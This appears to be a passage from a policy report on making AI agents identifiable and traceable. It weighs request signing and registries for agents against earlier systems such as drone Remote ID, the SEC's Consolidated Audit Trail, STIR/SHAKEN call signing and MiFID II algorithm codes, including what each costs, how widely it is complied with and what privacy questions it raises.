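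An archivist can create a key pair and publish a directory at almost no cost, so the technology itself favours nobody. The EFF has more reason to worry about commercial practice. In July 2025, Cloudflare added signatures to its verified bots programme on the same day it began testing a service for charging crawlers. Operators must register with Cloudflare before it counts them as verified, and "signed agents" must also follow its policy, according to Cloudflare's *The age of agents*. The charter's promises bind only the people who write the standard, so a website can still use the standard to exclude a rival.

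Anonymous authentication, as in Rescorla and Barnes's draft, would meet part of the objection. Nobody could trace the sender later, but that matters less when an agent is reading than when it is buying. The EFF is mainly defending access to public information, while courts mostly need to trace agents that have bought, changed or published something. Sites could accept anonymous visitors on public pages and ask for a name at checkout without giving up much access or traceability.

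However, a standard can't make sites behave this way. Lawmakers who require agents to identify themselves could also limit a dominant site's grounds for turning those agents away.

### What partial coverage achieves

If Meta and OpenAI signed all their agents' requests, a site could trace 89% of the agent requests in HUMAN's data to a company with customer records. That would settle many ordinary disputes, because most people who want a refund have dealt with an agent from a large provider that was not trying to hide.

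Signing helps sites detect impostors only if a provider signs all its agent's requests. Meta signs only a few of Muse's requests, so a site that receives an unsigned request in Muse's name can't tell whether it is genuine. If Meta signed every request and announced this, the site could reject unsigned ones as fakes.

An impostor could respond by posing as a person. People's browsers don't sign their requests, so a missing signature doesn't show that a visitor is an agent. A site that blocked all unsigned visitors would lose its human customers. Sites therefore need to combine signatures with checks that apply to people too, such as a login or a card payment.

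Coverage of traffic also overstates coverage of harm. Suppose 89,000 of 100,000 agent requests are signed and one in 1,000 of these is harmful, while one in 100 of the 11,000 unsigned requests is harmful:

harmful signed requests = 89,000 × 0.001 = 89

harmful unsigned requests = 11,000 × 0.01 = 110

Signatures would then cover 89% of the traffic but only 45% of the harm. These rates are invented, but real signatures would probably also cover a smaller share of the harm than of the traffic, because people who plan to cause harm have the strongest reason to avoid signing. Signing would still let investigators concentrate on a smaller group of requests.

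Coverage figures can also change quickly. Perplexity's Comet sent 47% of the agent traffic that HUMAN recorded in May 2026, but 3.6% in October. Rules written around the largest providers at one time could miss most of the traffic within months, unless they apply to any provider above a certain size.

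## What earlier identification and audit systems achieved

Regulators have already tried systems much like those proposed for AI agents, on drones, share trading and phone calls. These systems have run long enough to show how many people comply, what the systems cost and how much they help investigators.

### A licence plate for drones

Most drones in the United States have to identify themselves in flight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued this rule, known as Remote ID, in January 2021 and in effect gave operators until March 2024 to comply. A drone uses Wi-Fi or Bluetooth to broadcast its serial number, position, altitude and speed, along with the time and the position of its control station. Anyone nearby can read the signal with a phone. The FAA keeps the owner's name and contact details in a registry that the public can't search.

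Drone identification resembles the registry that Hadfield and colleagues propose for agents, except that a drone sends the same serial number on every flight, so neighbours can recognise it when it returns. A new number for each flight would prevent this, but GAO's *Drones* (2024), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, mentions such "session IDs" only as a future option.

The FAA's 2019 proposal would also have required drones to report over the internet to private companies, which would have stored the data for the agency. The FAA dropped this requirement because of difficulties it hadn't foreseen, so there is no central log of flights. It estimated that the final rule would cost $231 million over ten years in present value, according to GAO's *Report Under 5 U.S.C. § 801(a)(2)(A) on a Major Rule*. Spread evenly, that is about $27 million a year.

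Many owners have been slow to comply. The figures below are from April 2025, 13 months after the grace period ended, and come from ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a study by a group of universities for the FAA.

| Type of registration | Total | With Remote ID equipment | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial and other non-recreational | 415,095 | 207,665 | 50% |
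| Recreational | 456,169 | 139,166 | 31% |
| Both | 871,264 | 346,831 | 40% |

Not all the other registrations indicate a violation, because the FAA lets people fly without Remote ID in certain designated areas. But the table omits people who never registered, and it doesn't show whether those who have the equipment switch it on.

A drone's broadcast also has to reach a receiver. Receivers have a range of about ten miles at most, and ASSURE found no consolidated network of them. Where receivers exist, the data can be useful. Sensors in Indiana and Florida recorded 5,171 flights in about a year, including some above the legal limit of 400 feet. Researchers could also use the data to plot the path of a drone that had crashed into a skyscraper in Indianapolis.

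### Brennan v. Dickson

Tyler Brennan, a drone pilot who owns a company that sells drones, asked a federal appeals court to strike down the rule, arguing that it amounted to constant warrantless surveillance in violation of the Fourth Amendment. The D.C. Circuit (2022) rejected his challenge because people nearly always fly drones in public, where they can't reasonably expect a drone's location to stay private.

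In *Tyler Brennan v. Stephen Dickson*, Judge Pillard (2022), writing for the court, stressed how little Remote ID signals reveal. Recreational pilots flew about seven times a month, for 94 minutes in total. Only people nearby could receive the signals, and the FAA had no plans to store them. Under the rule, only the FAA could match a serial number to an owner, and only for airspace safety and security. Pillard contrasted this with a case in which the police had obtained days of a suspect's phone location records. She left open whether particular uses of Remote ID, such as following one pilot continuously, would be unconstitutional.

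A log of agents' activity would be harder to defend on these grounds, because it would be intimate in a way that makes it more like the phone records than a drone's flight path. An identifier without a central log would be closer to what the court approved.

Some of the limits the court relied on have since weakened. Until August 2023, the FAA could share owners' details from the registry with the police when this was relevant to its own enforcement. The Department of Transportation's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2023) now lets the FAA share them with federal, state, tribal, local or foreign agencies that are investigating any violation of law within their remit. The notice also makes all registration records permanent.

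The department didn't have to change the Remote ID rule to do this. It published a notice and allowed 30 days for comments, much as Pillard had said it would have to. If a registry of agents is supposed to disclose its records only in cases of serious harm, lawmakers should therefore put that limit in a statute, so the body that runs the registry can't loosen it.

The FAA chose not to store flight data, but others still can. ASSURE's researchers got a year of flight data from a private company's sensors and mapped where the operators had stood. A police force could ask such a company for the same records. Websites could likewise keep every agent identifier they receive, even if the registry keeps no log.

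### Forty-eight hours to find an owner

Remote ID was meant to help the police, but they struggled to use it. An officer who had picked up a drone's serial number had to ask an FAA agent for the owner's name. In January 2024 the whole country had 25 of these agents, who also worked on drug smuggling and other cases. GAO found that they typically replied within 48 hours, while most of the flights in ASSURE's study lasted less than 35 minutes. All seven police agencies that GAO asked said this process would significantly delay their response. State and local police also knew little about Remote ID.

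The FAA has since built a faster lookup tool called DiSCVR. GAO accepted in January 2026 that the tool met its recommendation, although the Justice Department had chosen not to take part. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) controls police access, partly through regional intelligence centres. Autonomy Global (*DiSCVR*) reported in March 2026 that the tool was active at 25 of 78 planned centres and that the registry contains personal data on young drone pilots.

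Most police forces still have to send their requests through DHS or the FAA. The FAA says DiSCVR's main benefit is ruling out drones that are flying lawfully. The tool can't detect a drone, and the lack of a record doesn't prove that a flight is illegal.

The refund claim in the flight case could easily wait two days for a name, but a similar delay would matter a great deal while an agent was breaking into a company's servers. A registry of agents would need staff or software that could answer urgent requests, and a way to check that the requests were lawful.

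Remote ID also has advantages that a system for agents would lack. Many drones broadcast the location of their control station, so an officer can go there without consulting the registry. An agent's internet address may lead only to a rented server in another country. The FAA could require manufacturers to build the transmitter into new drones, but a regulator couldn't do the same for agents, because people can copy them without a manufacturer.

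### A record of every order

On 6 May 2010 US share prices plunged and recovered in about half an hour. Regulators needed almost five months to publish an explanation of this "flash crash", partly because they had to piece together data from many sources. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule requiring the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body to build a single record, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT).

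Brokers and exchanges report when they receive, pass on, change, cancel or carry out an order for US-listed shares or options. They must file most of these reports by 8 a.m. on the next trading day. Coverage is close to complete because investors can reach the exchanges only through registered firms, and regulators can fine a firm that doesn't report.

The firms don't have to use the same number for an order. When one broker sends an order to another, both report the number attached to that particular transfer:

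- broker A reports: my order 71, sent to broker B as transfer 903
- broker B reports: transfer 903 from broker A, now my order 15
- broker B reports: my order 15, sent to the exchange as transfer 448

The central system matches the transfer numbers and joins the reports into a chain. AI agents could use the same method. In the flight case, the traveller's agent and the agency would both record the number of the message between them, and the agency and the airline would both record a different number for theirs. An investigator with all the records could then follow the request without a trace identifier that every company sees. But one missing report would break the chain, whereas a common identifier would still show that the remaining records belonged together.

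CAT also gives each customer a pseudonymous ID. The broker scrambles the customer's social security number, and the central system scrambles the result again to produce the ID. The ID is the same whichever broker the customer uses, so regulators can follow one person's trading across the whole market. Brokers don't see the IDs of their competitors' customers.

### Taking the names out

The original plan was to store customers' names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers as well. Brokers and privacy advocates objected that a single theft could expose tens of millions of investors. In 2020 the SEC allowed brokers to leave out social security numbers, account numbers and full dates of birth. In February 2025 it also exempted them from reporting the names, addresses and birth years of most individual customers. A regulator who notices suspicious trading can still trace a customer's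 trades by ID, but has to ask the broker for the name.

This is a useful precedent for keeping agents' records under pseudonyms. However, surveillance is still possible without names, because a permanent ID connects all of one person's trades. Investors who sued the SEC in Texas in 2024 argued that collecting everyone's trades without a warrant violates the Fourth Amendment.

The record has been useful to regulators. After shares in the video game retailer GameStop soared in January 2021, SEC staff used CAT to count the accounts that had traded them. The number rose from fewer than 10,000 a day at the start of the month to nearly 900,000 on 27 January. The staff published their report in October, more than eight months later, so a complete record doesn't necessarily make answers quick.

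CAT has also cost far more than planned. In 2016 the companies bidding to run it expected it to cost between $36.5 million and $55 million a year, but the 2025 budget was about $249 million. Neither figure includes what brokers spend preparing their reports.

In July 2025, the Eleventh Circuit Court of Appeals struck down the SEC's 2023 funding order for CAT, which had allowed the exchanges to pass their whole share of the cost on to brokers. The court found that the SEC hadn't justified this and had relied on an outdated economic analysis. It did not decide whether the SEC may collect the data. That September, the SEC relaxed some of CAT's processing requirements to save money.

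A similar record of everything agents do would probably be harder to build. A share order has a price, a quantity and a few other standard fields, while agents negotiate in ordinary language. Agents also have no equivalent of the registered broker, since anyone can run one. CAT is a better model for an industry that already has licensed firms. Banks and card networks, for example, could report the payments agents make. Somebody would have to decide at the start who pays for the system.

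### Signed phone calls

Fraudsters often fake the number on the recipient's screen so that a call appears to come from a bank or a neighbour. STIR/SHAKEN, a set of technical standards, lets phone companies sign calls to prevent this. In 2019, Congress passed a law requiring it, and large US phone companies had to adopt it on their internet-based networks by 30 June 2021.

The caller's phone company signs a short message,

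*m* = (caller's number, recipient's number, time, level of assurance, code for the call's origin)

*s* = Sign(phone company's private key, *m*),

and sends it along with the call. The recipient's phone company verifies the signature with a public key from a certificate, which only approved authorities can issue. This resembles Web Bot Auth, except that the phone company also has to declare how much it knows about the caller. Agent providers could make similar declarations.

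| Level | What the phone company vouches for | What an agent provider could vouch for |
|---|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer, who may use this number | It knows the principal, who authorised this action |
| B | It knows the customer but not whether they may use this number | It knows the principal but not whether they authorised this action |
| C | It knows only where the call entered its network | It knows only which company passed the request on |

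In late 2024, TransNexus, which sells software for signing calls, found that only about two in five calls between phone companies still had a signature when they arrived. Older telephone equipment can't carry the signature, so a single old link between two modern networks is enough to lose it. An agent that contacts a website directly avoids this problem, but a chain of agents could lose its trace identifier in the same way.

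### Why unwanted calls continued

The call-blocking company YouMail estimates that Americans received 58.5 billion automated calls in 2019 and 52.8 billion in 2024. Those totals include wanted calls, such as doctors' reminders. Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission about unwanted calls fell by a much larger proportion, from about 5 million in the 2021 financial year to about 2 million in 2024. Signing may have contributed, but regulators also sued callers and phone companies during those years, and the figures don't show how much each measure achieved.

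A signature can't stop a fraudster who rents a real number. The phone company may know the fraudster as a customer and correctly sign the calls at level A, because the system checks whether callers may use a number, not what they say on the call.

Phone companies can also vouch for callers too readily. In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. The calls appeared to come from a local Democratic organiser's number. Lingo Telecom had signed the calls at level A, relying on its customer's assurances.

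Although the signature was misleading, investigators traced the calls using phone companies' records. They started with the recipients' phone companies and asked each company in turn who had sent it the calls, which led them to Lingo, then to Lingo's customer, and then to Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined Kramer $6 million, and Lingo agreed to pay $1 million.

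Regulators could make agent credentials more reliable with penalties like Lingo's, so that a provider that vouched for a principal without checking would share the cost of the harm. The FCC can also shut a phone company out of the network. In August 2025 it removed more than 1,200 phone companies from a database of companies that had described their measures against illegal calls, and other phone companies then had to refuse calls from those removed. Card networks or large websites could similarly refuse agents from a provider that repeatedly vouched for impostors.

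These sanctions work best inside one country. Calls from abroad often reach the United States unsigned or with only a level C signature from the company that let them in. Agents can cross borders just as easily without going through a phone company.

STIR/SHAKEN reveals little new about callers, since the recipient's phone company already receives both numbers. The caller's name stays with the caller's own phone company. That could change under an October 2025 FCC proposal to show recipients a verified name alongside authenticated calls. This would help people recognise calls from their bank, but somebody calling from a women's refuge might need an exemption. An agent system that starts with pseudonyms could come under the same pressure to display names.

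### Codes for trading algorithms

European trading rules come closest to identifying the software behind a decision. Since January 2018, MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, and its companion regulation have required investment firms to state in their transaction reports whether a person or an algorithm made the decision. One field identifies the person or algorithm that decided to buy or sell, and another identifies the one that decided how to carry out the trade, such as which exchange to use. The firm must send the report to its national regulator by the end of the next working day.

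The firm chooses the identifier for each algorithm. It must give every set of code or trading strategy a unique identifier, use it consistently in all markets and never reassign it. A regulator who discovers that an algorithm has manipulated one share can therefore search for the firm's other trades that used the same algorithm. If a person and an algorithm both contributed to a decision, the firm reports whichever was primarily responsible.

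Separate fields for the two decisions would also help in the flight case, where one agent may have chosen business class and another may have paid for it. The rule about primary responsibility is less helpful because it lets the firm decide whether to name its employee or its software, and a firm facing a refund claim would have an interest in which one it names.

The codes also don't describe what an algorithm does or show whether two firms use the same one. If ten firms bought the same faulty algorithm from a software company, it would appear under ten unrelated codes. The problem would be worse for AI agents, since so many products share a model. A record for agents would need a common code for the model as well as each company's own code for the agent.

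An order can carry short numeric codes in place of traders' and clients' national identity numbers, which gives their identities some protection on the way to the exchange. The firm gives the exchange the key to these codes separately. Other traders never see who placed the order, but the transaction report that regulators receive identifies individual clients, usually by a national identity number or a code made from their name and date of birth.

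Regulators have published little about how often the algorithm codes solve a case, so the benefit is hard to measure. Records in the wider reporting system can easily be wrong. In 2019 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined Goldman Sachs £34.3 million for errors affecting 220 million transaction reports over almost ten years. Most of those reports predate the algorithm codes, but they came from a large bank with a compliance department and a legal duty to report accurately. Small companies that run agents would probably make more mistakes, so any reporting duty would need regular checks against other firms' records.

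The reports are also expensive. In November 2025 the same authority proposed dropping 13 of the 65 fields in Britain's version of the report, along with other cuts that it expected to save firms more than £100 million a year. A regulator designing a record for agents could start with the few fields investigators are most likely to need.

MiFID II can require all this because investment firms need a licence and must test their trading algorithms and keep records of them. A regulator could impose similar duties on banks or airlines that use agents. It would lack that leverage over MJ Rathbun's operator, who needed no licence and could have given the agent a new code every day.
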